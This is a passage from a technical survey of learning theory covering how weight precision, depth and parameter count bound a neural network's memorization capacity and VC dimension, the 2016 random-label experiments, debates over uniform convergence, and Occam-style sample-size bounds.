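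Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random data so that their measurements wouldn't depend on the content of the facts. Each training sequence has 64 tokens, drawn independently from a list of 2,048, so it carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A standard compression method can turn the probability a trained model assigns to a sequence into a code, which is shorter when the probability is higher. If the code for a training sequence takes 200 bits, the model has stored the other 504. The model's capacity is the largest total number of bits it stores, across data sets of different sizes. This can't exceed the total length of the weights, so WB is an upper limit here too.

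For models with 1 to 8 layers, the total memorized stopped rising at about 3.6 bits per parameter once the data set was large enough. Morris and colleagues then found that models with 16-bit weights stored 3.51 bits per parameter on average, and models with 32-bit weights stored 3.83. Doubling the bits per weight raised storage by only 9 percent, so the share of available bits in use fell from 22 to 12 percent.

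bfloat16 and float32 have the same number of sign and exponent bits, so float32's 16 extra bits are all low-order digits of the weight, where bit extraction would store most of the labels. In training, the extra bits increased the amount memorized by only about 0.3 bits per weight.

The results depend on how long training lasts. In a follow-up, Tan, Du and Feng (*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, 2026) trained a model with 2.2 million parameters and measured 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps and 3.95 after 256,000. At that point the figure was still rising by 2 to 4 percent with each doubling of the number of steps. They mainly studied LoRA adapters, small sets of trainable weights added to a frozen model, which stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. Among adapters with about 37,000 parameters, those in the feedforward layers stored 3.06 bits per parameter and those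 in the attention layers stored 2.03.

How much an adapter can store also depends on the frozen model it is attached to. On a frozen model with random weights, an adapter stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the model's output scale was so small that no token could get a probability above about 2 percent. When Tan and colleagues added one trainable number to rescale the output, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter, so the small output scale had kept it from using most of its capacity.

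Random class labels give a much lower figure than random sequences. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeats the measurement with random labels on Transformers of six widths and finds about 0.78 bits per parameter. The figure is lower possibly because a classifier has to recognize each input to return a label of only a few bits, whereas every token that a model can predict in a random sequence counts toward the total.

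## How weights, depth and bits per weight combine, from 2021

In 2021 Vardi and colleagues showed that a network can memorize data with fewer weights if each weight has more bits, with total storage staying about the same. The bounds on VC dimension similarly relate the number of weights W, the depth L and the bits per weight B.

For a fixed architecture, two upper bounds apply at once. Counting weight settings gives WB. Counting regions gives a constant times WL log W for real weights, and restricting the weights to a finite list can't increase the VC dimension. If the network computes exactly with its stored weights, then

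VC dimension ≤ min(WB, C·WL log W)

for some constant C.

### A matching lower bound

The published lower bounds are for real weights, but a version that includes B, the number of bits per weight, follows from them in a few steps. The bit-extraction network of Bartlett and colleagues stores m labels in each of n weights, one per binary digit, and its largest constant is 2^(m+2). A fixed-point format can hold all the network's parameters exactly in 2m + 4 bits, with m digits after the point, m + 3 before it and one bit for the sign. With B bits per weight, m can therefore be as large as (B − 4)/2, rounded down.

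Depth also limits m. The network reads r digits in each block of five layers, so L layers can read at most r(L − 3)/5 digits. If r is half of log₂(W/L), as in the original proof, and W/L is large, at least half of the W weights remain to store labels. If B allows fewer digits than the depth does, the spare layers can pass the answer on at a cost of two parameters each. Some architectures therefore shatter at least

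c·W·min(B, L log(W/L))

points, for some constant c > 0.

This requires L and W/L to be above some constant, B to be at least 6, and the format to have about as many digits before the point as after it. For smaller B, a single unit with one-bit weights shatters about W points, which is the same order. If the format has only three digits before the point, a variant of the base-3 method avoids large constants by writing the labels in base 4 with only the digits 0 and 1. Each label again takes two bits, but reading several digits at once would need larger constants, so this version gives W·min(B, L) without the logarithm.

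The upper and lower bounds agree up to a constant factor when L is at most W^0.99, since log W and log(W/L) then have the same order. The upper bound holds for every architecture, but the lower bound holds only for some. For example, the output of a network with one input and one hidden layer of n ReLUs has at most n + 1 straight pieces and changes sign at most n + 1 times. The VC dimension is therefore at most n + 2, however many bits each of the 3n + 1 parameters has.

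### One million weights

The table shows how many points, in millions, bit extraction shatters with a million weights. Each entry uses the value of r that gives the most points.

| Bits per weight | 8 layers | 23 layers | 103 layers | Counting bound WB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 8 |
| 16 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 16 |
| 32 | 10.9 | 14.0 | 14.0 | 32 |
| 64 | 10.9 | 29.4 | 30.0 | 64 |
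| 128 | 10.9 | 36.5 | 61.7 | 128 |
| 512 | 10.9 | 36.5 | 144.3 | 512 |

Extra bits increase the number of points roughly in proportion until the layers can't read any more digits. That limit is 28 bits per weight with 8 layers, 84 with 23 layers and 324 with 103 layers. Each limit is between a fifth and a quarter of L log₂(W/L).

Those figures show where extra precision stops helping this construction, but other ways of using the same weights might benefit from more bits. For the 8-layer network that shatters 10.9 million points, region counting gives an upper bound of about 181 million with real weights. The theorems therefore guarantee that extra bits eventually stop helping, but for this network they only place the limit somewhere below 181 bits per weight.

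Depth matters little when the weights have few bits. In a deep network with ordinary 16-bit or 32-bit weights, the maximum VC dimension is of order WB, which doesn't depend on L, whereas the familiar formula WL log W grows with every added layer even if W stays the same. At 16 bits, a network with 103 layers shatters no more points than one with 8 layers, and the counting bound of 16 million applies at any depth.

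### How many digits affect the output

VC dimension depends only on the sign of the output, so we use covering numbers to see how many digits of a weight affect the output's value. The covering number of a class at accuracy ε is the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class is within ε of one of them. Its logarithm is roughly the number of bits needed to describe any member of the class to that accuracy.

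Ou and Bölcskei determine this number up to constant factors in the logarithm, for fully connected networks of width N and depth L whose weights are real numbers of size at most M. For inputs between 0 and 1, the logarithm has order

N²L · (L log(N + 1) + L log M + log(1/ε)).

N²L is approximately the number of weights, so the expression in brackets is the number of useful bits per weight. The lower bound requires width and depth of at least 60, ε below 1/2 and M of at least 1.

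The upper bound comes from rounding the weights. Let L be the number of layers, N the largest layer width and M the largest absolute value of a weight. If we change every weight by at most δ, the error can grow by a factor of up to (N + 1)M in each layer, so the output changes by at most L(N + 1)^L M^(L−1) δ. In the 784-512-512-1 network, N is 784 and L is 3. If M is at most 1 and the pixel values lie between 0 and 1, then 38 binary digits after the point keep every output within 0.01 of its original value, even in the worst case, where all the rounding errors add up in the same direction.

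For the lower bound, Ou and Bölcskei use piecewise linear functions with about N²L bends. Networks of the given size can compute all of them, and enough of them are clearly different to match the upper bound. If M is fixed and ε isn't extremely small, the number of useful bits per weight has order L log N. This is also the order at which extra precision stops increasing the VC dimension, as long as the depth is at most some power of the width.

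Large weights increase the covering number because they can spread the outputs further apart without changing the labels. That is why M appears here but not in the region-counting bound.

### Three regimes in function approximation

*Three Quantization Regimes for ReLU Networks*, by Ou, Schenkel and Bölcskei, finds the same dependence on precision when networks approximate functions. The functions have one input between 0 and 1, values between −1 and 1, and slope at most 1. The weights have precision b, meaning b binary digits after the point, two before it and a sign. The paper studies the smallest error that networks of width N, depth L and precision b can achieve on the function that is hardest to approximate.

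Three separate arguments give lower bounds on this error. One is based on storage. If we divide the interval into n equal cells and, in each cell, either put a tent of height 1/(2n) or leave the function flat, we get 2^n functions, any two of which differ by 1/(2n) somewhere. No network can approximate two of them with error below 1/(4n), so approximating them all that closely takes at least 2^n different networks, and therefore n bits to tell the networks apart. Each network has on the order of N²Lb bits in total, so the error is at least of order 1/(N²Lb).

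The VC dimension also limits how small the error can be. As with the smooth functions in Nagler's paper, networks that approximate all the functions closely enough must shatter one point per cell. By the region-counting bound, the error is therefore at least of order 1/(N²L²(log N + log L)), even with real weights.

The remaining limit comes from the precision of the output. Every weight is a multiple of 2^(−b), so multiplying a number by a weight can add up to b binary digits after the point, while adding numbers together adds none. At the input 1, the output of a network with L layers is therefore a multiple of 2^(−Lb). If the target function is the constant 2^(−Lb)/2, the network's error at that input is at least 2^(−Lb)/2, however wide the layers are.

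Ou, Schenkel and Bölcskei then construct networks that nearly reach whichever limit is largest, provided that width and depth are above some constant.

| Regime | Digits after the point, b | Smallest worst-case error | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-quantization | below order (log N)/L | falls exponentially in Lb | digits of the output |
| Proper quantization | from there to order L log N | order 1/(N²Lb) | storage |
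| Over-quantization | above order L log N | order 1/(N²L² log N) | VC dimension |

In the exponential regime, the upper and lower bounds have different bases, so they determine the error less precisely than in the middle regime. In the over-quantization regime, the two bounds match up to a constant unless the depth grows faster than any fixed power of the width.

The under-quantization regime is often empty, since b is at least 1 and (log N)/L is below 1 unless the network is very shallow for its width. It also has no counterpart in the VC dimension results, because a label depends only on the sign of the output, not its precise value. The other two regimes correspond to the two terms in min(WB, WL log W).

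For a given amount of storage, every bit is useful over a wider range of precisions in deep networks than in shallow ones. A network of width 500 and depth 4 has about a million weights, as does one of width 100 and depth 100. Ignoring constants, the middle regime covers 2 to 36 digits for the first network and 1 to 664 for the second.

### Replacing long weights with more layers

To prove the upper bounds, Ou, Schenkel and Bölcskei start with a network whose weights are real numbers between −1 and 1. They round the weights to about 12L log₂ N digits, which is enough to keep the error at the same order. For width 1,024 and depth 10, this is about 1,200 digits per weight. To get results for lower precision, they convert the network into a deeper one with weights that have fewer digits.

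Multiplying a number x by a single long weight shows why this is possible. In binary, the eight-digit weight 0.10110110 equals 0.1011 + 0.0001·0.0110. One layer can compute 0.0110·x, and the next can multiply the result by 0.0001 and add 0.1011·x, so each layer uses only four-digit weights. A weight with k times as many digits as the format allows takes k such steps. All the weights of a layer can go through these steps in parallel, while extra units pass the inputs forward.

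The general theorem covers weights with ka + 1 digits before the point and kb after it. Any network of width N and depth L with such weights has an exact equivalent of width at most 16N and depth at most (k + 2)L, whose weights have only a + 1 digits before the point and b after it. The total number of bits stays of the same order, although the bound allows it to increase by a factor of up to 768. Ou, Schenkel and Bölcskei compare this tradeoff with sigma-delta converters, which measure an electrical signal more often to use fewer bits per measurement.

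The earlier paper *The universal approximation power of finite-width deep ReLU networks* (2018) reduces the size of the weights instead of their number of digits. It shows that a network with weights no larger than M has an equivalent network with weights no larger than 2 and about log₂ M times as many layers. The width can also increase from N to 2N(N + 1). For width 100 and weights up to 1,024, the new network has up to 13 times as many layers and a width of 20,200, so it may need far more storage.

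A deep network can't always be replaced by a shallow one with more bits per weight and the same total storage. If each weight in the shallow network has far more than L log W bits, the region-counting bound still limits that network's VC dimension to order WL log W. The deep network may be able to use all its bits, and if so, it can produce some labelings that the shallow one can't produce with any choice of weights.

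### Replacing neurons with longer weights

Using more bits per weight can also reduce the number of neurons required. He and Papakonstantinou (2022), in *Deep Neural Networks*, propose measuring a ReLU network's size by the precision or magnitude of its weights as well as its depth and number of neurons, because networks with unlimited precision have unreasonable computing power.

*The Effect of Weight Precision on the Neuron Count* (2024) gives an algorithm that uses more precise weights to reduce the number of neurons. For any high-complexity function with Boolean inputs, it reduces the number by an exponential factor, but takes exponential time to compute the weights.

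The VC bounds limit how far the number of weights can be reduced. A class of networks that can compute every Boolean function of n binary inputs shatters all 2^n input vectors. By the O(W²) bound, it therefore needs at least on the order of 2^(n/2) weights, which is still exponential in n, no matter how many bits each weight has. For 40 inputs, ignoring constants, that is about a million weights, compared with about a trillion entries in a truth table.

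He and Papakonstantinou also prove that networks of the same size generally can't exchange neurons for precision if size includes precision. They show that high precision can't significantly reduce the number of neurons if the algorithm that generates the network has to run in polynomial time. The weights that save so many neurons exist, but no efficient algorithm can find them in general. The lower bounds from bit extraction likewise show only that suitable weights exist.

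### Counting bits instead of parameters

Approximation theory usually measures the size of a method by its number of parameters. Mao and Xu (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, give an extreme example of how misleading this can be. The formula

θ₁ cos(θ₂ cos(⌊θ₃x⌋))

has three parameters, and by choosing them well we can approximate any continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 as closely as we like. Like the class sin(θx) > 0, it works by packing unlimited information into real numbers.

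For functions of d inputs whose first r derivatives have bounded average squared size, polynomials with P coefficients have an approximation error of order P^(−r/d). Deep ReLU networks with P parameters achieve an error of order P^(−2r/d), so they need only about the square root of the number of parameters that polynomials need for the same error.

Mao and Xu then count the bits needed to describe these functions. No method using Q bits can guarantee an error below order Q^(−r/d) for all of them. Polynomials nearly reach this limit, because each coefficient needs only order log P bits. For the deep networks, Mao and Xu use a published construction in which the weights can be as large as 2^(CL), for a constant C. By their estimate of the rounding error, each parameter then needs order P² bits, for a total of order P³. With Q bits in total, the error is therefore of order Q^(−2r/(3d)), which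 is worse than for polynomials.

The factor P² comes from the covering-number formula. At fixed width, the depth L is proportional to P, and with weights of size M = 2^(CL) the term L log M has order L², which is order P². But Mao and Xu point out that their bound on the weights may not be sharp and that better constructions could improve the rate.

Nagler's construction, which keeps all weights below a fixed size, suggests that the rate does improve. It approximates functions whose derivatives are bounded at every point instead of on average, but the error has the same order for a given number of parameters. With bounded weights and fixed width, the rounding argument requires only order L bits per weight, so the network uses order P² bits in total and reaches the limit Q^(−r/d). The table compares the methods for r = d and an error of 1/10,000, ignoring constant factors.

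| Method | Parameters | Bits per parameter | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomials | 10,000 | 27 | 270,000 |
| Deep network, large weights | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Deep network, bounded weights | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Minimum for any method | – | – | 10,000 |

Mao and Xu are therefore right that the deep network's apparent advantage disappears, because the network can't beat a limit that polynomials reach, up to a logarithm. But the loss in their estimate comes from one construction with very large weights, so their calculation doesn't show that deep networks waste bits.

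The same limit applies to methods other than networks. In *Description Complexity Bounds for Analytic Approximations of Lipschitz Functions*, Vozmishchev (2026) studies formulas built from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and the exponential function. For functions of one input with slope at most 1, the number of bits needed for error Δ has order 1/Δ. Vozmishchev also cites earlier work by Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk, who found that different kinds of networks divide a fixed amount of information differently between the number of weights and their precision.

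Mao and Xu make a similar argument about shallow networks, which are known to approximate Barron functions well in any number of dimensions. Barron functions are limits of weighted combinations of ReLU units with a bound on the total weight. A network with P parameters approximates them with an error of order P^(−1/2 − 3/(2d)), which is below P^(−1/2) for every dimension d. But describing this class takes about as many bits as describing a class of functions with (d + 3)/2 derivatives, or 51.5 derivatives in 100 dimensions. Polynomials approximate functions that smooth at the same rate. Mao and Xu conclude that the rate is good because the class of functions is small, not because the network has an advantage.

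This conclusion is too strong if the aim is to choose a method for a particular problem, because two classes can take the same number of bits to describe and still contain different functions. A single ReLU unit is a Barron function, but its slope jumps at the kink, so it doesn't have 51 derivatives and the fast rate for polynomials doesn't apply to it. A shallow network, however, represents it exactly with one unit.

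## What the bounds promise about sample size, and the random-label experiments of 2016

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) means choosing the function in a class that makes the fewest training errors. If the class has a finite VC dimension and there are enough independent examples from one distribution, the chosen function probably has a true error within ε of the lowest in the class.

The lowest error in the class may still be high. If the labels follow the exclusive-or of two binary inputs and all four inputs are equally likely, the best linear threshold gets one of them wrong, so more data can't bring its error below 25 percent. For this kind of reason, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) calls the justification for ERM model-relative. The guarantee also doesn't cover data from a different distribution, such as rotated digits for a network trained on upright ones.

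The theorem also assumes that the learner finds the minimum. *Is ERM enough?* (2023), lecture slides from the University of British Columbia, points out that people who train deep networks don't do ERM, because finding the exact minimum is computationally hard.

### Sample sizes for the 784-512-512-1 network

This network has one output, so it can sort 28-by-28-pixel images into two classes, such as odd and even handwritten digits. MNIST, the standard collection of such digits, has 60,000 training images.

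If ε = δ = 0.05 and some setting of the weights labels every possible image correctly, then (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε examples are enough, where ln|H| is at most 0.693 times the number of bits that store the weights. This comes to about 295 million examples with 32-bit weights and 9.2 million with 1-bit weights.

Without that assumption, the learner needs uniform convergence, with every function's training error within ε/2 of its true error. For a single function, the chance of a larger difference is at most 2e^(−mε²/2), by Hoeffding's inequality. Adding up these chances over the whole class and setting the total equal to δ gives

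m = 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / ε².

| Bits per weight | Examples needed if some weights fit perfectly | Examples needed for any labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 million | 369 million |
| 8 | 74 million | 3.0 billion |
| 32 | 295 million | 11.8 billion |

For exact real weights, the region-counting bound limits the VC dimension to 24.9 million. The formula of Blumer and colleagues then requires about 32 billion examples, even if some setting of the weights fits perfectly.

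A function with true error above one half fits all 60,000 MNIST training images with probability below 2^(−60,000). Counting can therefore rule out every such function only if the class has fewer than 2^60,000 members. The network can represent up to 2^665,089 functions even at 1 bit per weight, so the formula can't guarantee an error below one half on MNIST. Guaranteeing an error of at most 5 percent would require a class that about 4,300 bits can describe. That is 135 weights of 32 bits, fewer than the 785 parameters of a single linear unit that reads every pixel.

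### Why some distributions really need that much data

The lower bound of Ehrenfeucht and colleagues has nearly the same form as the upper bound, so better proofs can't remove the dependence on VC dimension. The argument uses d points that the class shatters. One point has probability 1 − 4ε, the other d − 1 rare points share the remaining 4ε equally, and coin tosses determine all the labels. After (d − 1)/(8ε) examples, the learner has drawn rare points (d − 1)/2 times on average, so on average it has missed at least half of them. It can only guess their labels, so its average error is at least 4ε · ½ · ½ = ε.

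To apply this to the 784-512-512-1 network, we need a lower bound on its VC dimension. Two ReLUs can reproduce a threshold unit on any finite set of points, so the 512 units of the first hidden layer can act as 256 threshold units. By Baum's 1988 construction, these can label 256 · 784 = 200,704 points in general position in every possible way, and the second hidden layer can pass the result on. The VC dimension is therefore at least 200,704 if the weights are precise enough. So at ε = 0.05 there is a distribution on which any learner's expected error, averaged over the possible labelings, is at least 5 percent until it has about 500,000 training examples.

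The labels in that distribution are coin tosses, so the label of one point carries no information about any other. Handwriting is different, because one picture of a 7 looks much like the next. Suppose the right function is on a list of 1,000 candidates that the learner fixed in advance and tries first. The finite-class formula then gives a sample size of 198, however many other functions the network can compute. A large VC dimension therefore shows that a guarantee for all tasks needs a lot of data, not that any given task does.

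A comment under *VC Theory Overview*, a 2023 post by the AI safety researcher Joar Skalse, makes the same point. The bounds are tight in a sense, but they allow for an adversary who chooses the distribution to work against the learner's inductive bias. On typical problems, a learner whose inductive bias suits the data can do much better.

### The random-label experiments

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and three coauthors tested whether standard networks can fit noise in practice. They trained each network on a set of images with the true labels, then on a copy with each label replaced by a random class, keeping the architecture and all the training settings the same.

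CIFAR10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and ImageNet has 1,281,167 in 1,000 classes. The table gives error rates in percent for networks trained without explicit regularization, meaning methods such as weight decay and dropout that discourage complicated fits. An MLP is a fully connected network, here with one or three hidden layers of 512 units.

| Network and data | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
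|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR10 | 0.0 | 14.3 | 0.0 | 90.2 |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR10 | 0.0 | 23.9 | 0.2 | 90.1 |
| MLP 3×512, CIFAR10 | 0.0 | 47.6 | 0.0 | 89.5 |
| MLP 1×512, CIFAR10 | 0.0 | 49.5 | 0.7 | 89.4 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 0.5 | 40.2 | 4.8 | 99.9 |

The CIFAR10 networks have between 1.2 and 1.7 million parameters. When trained on random labels, the networks still fit all or nearly all of the training labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer. Their test error was necessarily at the level of guessing. When Zhang and coauthors randomized only some of the labels, the CIFAR10 networks still fit the training set perfectly, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

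The VC bound has to hold for every distribution, including one that attaches random labels to these images. For that distribution, training produces a function with training error 0 and true error 90 percent, so with 50,000 examples the bound on the gap between the two must be at least 90 points. The bound depends only on the function class and the sample size, so it is the same for the true labels, where the actual gap for the small Inception network is 14 points. The bound therefore becomes useful only when there are more examples than the network can fit with random labels.

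The same paper describes the networks as able to shatter their training data, and UBC's slides repeat this. Strictly, shattering requires fitting every possible labeling, and the experiment tries only a few random ones. But those few successes suggest that the networks can fit most labelings. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class that produces at least half of all two-valued labelings of 50,000 points has a VC dimension of at least 25,000.

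The lower bounds of the 1990s used specially chosen points and weights, so it remained possible that ordinary training on ordinary images never finds functions that fit arbitrary labels. The random-label experiments of 2016 made that implausible.

The older explanation also fails when explicit regularization is taken into account. On ImageNet, data augmentation, dropout and weight decay together cut test error from 40.2 to 22.2 percent, but the network still fit 91 percent of the random labels with dropout and weight decay switched on. Only the small AlexNet failed to fit random labels under weight decay.

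Zhang and coauthors also studied linear methods, where gradient descent started from zero finds the perfect fit to the training data with the smallest weights. On MNIST, such a fit with a Gaussian kernel has a test error of 1.2 percent. Small weights can't fully explain the low error, because preprocessing the images with wavelets halved it but increased the size of the weights from about 220 to 390.

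Zhang, Bengio and colleagues republished the 2016 paper in 2021 as *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, adding a survey of later work. They judged that a full mathematical account was still missing.

### Can uniform convergence explain generalization at all?

The experiments are evidence against explaining generalization with bounds that cover every function an architecture can compute. Many theorists responded by considering only the functions that training tends to find, such as those of networks whose weights stay close to their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) argue in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that bounds on these narrower classes can also fail to explain generalization.

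They first checked how two well-known bounds of this type change with the number of training examples, m. They trained five-layer networks of width 1,024 on MNIST, one image at a time. Test error fell roughly as m^(−0.43), while the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. At these rates, ten times as much data reduces the error by 63 percent and increases the bounds almost fivefold. The bounds depend on the size of the weights, which increased with m. Their dependence on m improved when training used larger batches. A plain VC bound is very large, but it falls as 1/√m.

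Nagarajan and Kolter then proved that no choice of class helps in the following example. Each input has a short part x₁ = 2yu, where y is the label (1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The rest, x₂, is random noise in D dimensions with squared length about 32. A linear classifier starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step for each example, which gives

w₁ = 2mu and w₂ = the sum of y·x₂ over the training examples.

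On a new input, the first part contributes w₁·x₁ = 4y. The noise contributes almost nothing if D is much larger than m, because random directions in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. New inputs therefore almost always get the right label. On a training input, the noise matches its own copy inside w₂ and adds about 32y, for a total of 36y.

Reversing the noise in every example of the training set S gives a set S′ that is just as likely to be drawn. On S′ the classifier's output is about 4y − 32y = −28y, so it gets every label wrong. Uniform convergence may ignore a fraction δ of all training sets, but it must ignore the same sets for every classifier. If δ is at most 1/4, then with probability at least 1/2 neither S nor S′ is ignored. The gap between training and true error is then nearly 1 for some classifier and data set, even if the class contains only classifiers that this learner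 produces, all of them nearly perfect.

A ReLU network showed the same effect. Nagarajan and Kolter drew points from two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and trained a network with 100,000 hidden units to tell them apart. Its test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 examples. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label to match. The network misclassified all of these new points, although they have the same distribution as the original ones.

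In both examples, the bad data set makes a good classifier look bad. A guarantee against overfitting only has to rule out the opposite mistake, where a bad classifier looks good. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their result covers only two-sided bounds, which limit both mistakes, but point out that existing techniques are two-sided. They also leave open whether uniform convergence works when training includes explicit regularization.

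### The replies

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, compare the learned function h with a substitute Q that fits the training data less closely. The expected gap for h splits into three parts:

- how much the true error of h exceeds that of Q
- the gap between the true and training error of Q
- how much the training error of Q exceeds that of h.

Uniform convergence has to control only the middle part. In linear regression with more parameters than examples, Q can be the function that the same method would have learned from labels without noise. In a problem modeled on Nagarajan and Kolter's, discarding a few bits of information about the training set is enough. Uniform convergence then explains part of the good performance, and the rest requires other arguments.

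*On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020) proposes another reply, which keeps the learned function but considers only functions that fit the training data perfectly. The paper points out that classical theory already does this when zero training error is expected. The restriction removes the troublesome pair in the linear example, because the classifier learned from S misclassifies every point in S′.

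Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, proved that the idea works for linear regression with Gaussian inputs. Let T be the average squared length of an input, n the number of examples and σ² the variance of the label noise. With high probability, every weight vector of length at most B that fits the data perfectly has true squared error at most about B²T/n. If the inputs vary in enough directions, a perfect fit exists with B close to ‖w*‖ + σ√(n/T), where w* is the true weight vector. Putting this into the bound gives

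(σ + ‖w*‖√(T/n))².

When the second term is small, this is close to σ², the lowest error any predictor can have. So a bound over a whole class can show that predictors that fit noisy data perfectly still have close to the lowest possible error. The proof depends on Gaussian inputs, and a deep network isn't a linear function of its weights. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) concludes that replies of this kind need either a substitute predictor or a restricted setting, and that tight bounds for modern networks on real data are still missing.

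Bounds that use the training set and the learned function but assume nothing about the distribution or the training method are also limited. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proved that if a class has VC dimension d and there are at most d/2 examples, any such estimate of the true error is off by at least about 1/8 for a large share of learning methods and distributions.

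A rough argument shows where 1/8 comes from. After d/2 draws from d equally likely points, at least half the points are unseen. The learned function may get all of these right if the method happens to suit the task, giving a true error of 0, or get half of them wrong if it doesn't, giving a true error of at least 1/4. The training set and the learned function look the same in both cases. An estimate of 1/8 is off by at least 1/8 in either case.

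The 784-512-512-1 network has VC dimension at least 200,704 if its weights are precise enough, so the theorem covers training sets of up to 100,352 examples, including one as large as MNIST. Practitioners measure the error on separate test images, which the theorem doesn't rule out. Gastpar and colleagues recommend bounds for particular combinations of training method and distribution, though they acknowledge that their result can be interpreted in other ways.

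### Many weights, low VC dimension

A network's VC dimension can also be far smaller than its number of weights. Wang and Scott (2021), in *VC Dimension of Partially Quantized Neural Networks in the Overparametrized Regime*, study networks whose first nonlinear layer has k threshold units, which depend on at most r linear combinations of the d inputs. Later layers can be of any size and may use ReLUs, but they receive only k bits.

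With r = 2, the threshold units are k lines in a plane, and the rest of the network only decides how to label the regions between them. Twenty lines form at most 211 regions. However many weights the later layers have, they can't do more than choose 211 labels. Wang and Scott prove that the VC dimension is at most

8 · ( k(d + 1)(2 + ⌈log₂ k⌉) + C(k, 0) + … + C(k, r) ).

For k = 20, d = 10 and r = 2, this is 14,008. A standard construction that can compute every function of the 20 bits uses a ReLU layer of about a million units and more than 20 million weights.

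On 121 data sets from the UCI repository, a public collection of mostly small problems, these networks matched the accuracy of two full-precision designs, so good accuracy doesn't require a VC dimension as large as the number of weights. But the guarantee is still weak in practice. In the example with 20 threshold units, the formula of Blumer and colleagues requires 18 million examples at ε = 0.05. The lower VC dimension comes from rounding the signals between layers to single bits, and storing ordinary ReLU weights in fewer bits doesn't have this effect.

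### What remains of the theory

*VC Theory Overview* (Skalse, 2023) sets out the classical results as background for a later post, *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. Singular learning theory treats training as Bayesian updating and measures a solution's complexity by roughly how many parameters still matter near it. Skalse argues that it doesn't explain why networks generalize, partly because its theorems concern unlimited data. Skalse holds that classical theory already gives a "fully adequate" account of that case for any learner with finite VC dimension. The open question is why networks do well with little data.

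One commenter called this an overstatement because the bounds are far looser than what people see in practice, and suggested that the theory is at best a useful toy model. Skalse replied that the claim covers only cases with enough data to overcome the learner's inductive bias. Skalse agreed that the theory is inadequate where that bias still matters, and that it is of very little use on data from a different distribution.

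Skalse is right on that narrower reading, but the claim is weak. A lookup table with one entry for every possible 28-by-28 image with 8-bit pixels has 2^6,272 entries and a VC dimension equal to that number. Because this is finite, the table also learns perfectly given unlimited data. In the theory, the table and the network differ only in how much data they need. The network needs 295 million examples at 32 bits per weight, thousands of times the size of MNIST, so classical theory explains learning with far more data than practitioners have.

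Skalse illustrates the small-data puzzle by contrasting a network of 500,000 parameters, which learns well from 50,000 MNIST images, with a polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points, which should do badly. Another commenter objected that many polynomial fits also improve as the degree rises far beyond the number of points. UBC's slides suggest that both can happen. They show polynomials of degree 1,000 fitted exactly to noisy values of a cubic, with the smallest possible coefficients each time. The fit is awful when the coefficients multiply ordinary powers of x, but acceptable when they multiply Legendre polynomials, which are mutually orthogonal. The class of functions is the same in both cases, so its VC dimension can't account for the difference.

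Skalse's explanation is that simple functions take up exponentially more of a network's weight space than complicated ones, so training is likely to land on a simple function that fits. Daniel Murfet, who works on singular learning theory, separates the question of how a model with too many parameters can generalize at all from the question of why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. Murfet thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering the first question, and agrees with Skalse that it doesn't answer the second.

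A further comment raises a difficulty for Skalse's explanation. Any simple rule for turning weights into functions can assign only a small share of its weight space to each very complicated function, and this is also true of ordinary polynomial fits. The explanation still needs to show why neural networks assign so much of their weight space to the simple functions that turn out to be useful.

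## Sample-size guarantees from description length and random networks

The finite-class formula treats every function in a class alike, so the sample size for a network is proportional to WB even if training finds a very simple function. A small change to the proof makes the guarantee depend on the learned function instead. Before seeing any data, we give each function h a prior probability P(h). These probabilities can differ, but they must add up to at most 1.

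### The Occam bound

With probability at least 1 − δ over m independent examples, every function h that fits all of them has true error at most

ε(h) = (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / m.

The proof follows the finite-class one. A function h with true error above ε(h) fits m examples with probability at most e^(−ε(h)m), which is now exactly δP(h). Adding up over all functions, the chance that any such function fits the data is at most δ. To guarantee an error of at most ε, we solve for m:

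m = (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The Occam bound is named after *Occam's Razor*, a 1987 paper by Blumer and colleagues. If we treat all 2^(WB) weight settings as different functions with equal probability, ln(1/P(h)) equals WB ln 2 and the bound becomes the finite-class formula.

A binary code is one way to choose unequal probabilities. If no codeword is the beginning of another, we can give a function with a codeword of ℓ bits the probability 2^(−ℓ), and the total is at most 1. Each bit of description then adds 0.693/ε to the number of examples needed. With 60,000 examples and ε = δ = 0.05, the description can have up to about 4,300 bits. This is the same figure we found for MNIST as a limit on the whole class, but here it limits only the description of the learned function, so the class can be as large as we like.

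For example, we could describe a 784-512-512-1 network with 8-bit weights by listing its nonzero weights, using 20 bits for each position and 8 for each value. This code covers every setting of the weights, but 4,300 bits are enough for only about 150 nonzero weights. We also have to choose the code before seeing the data. Otherwise we could give whatever function we learned a one-bit codeword and claim a generalization guarantee that isn't valid.

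Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, states a version that allows training errors. For errors between 0 and 1, the gap between true and training error is at most

√( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ).

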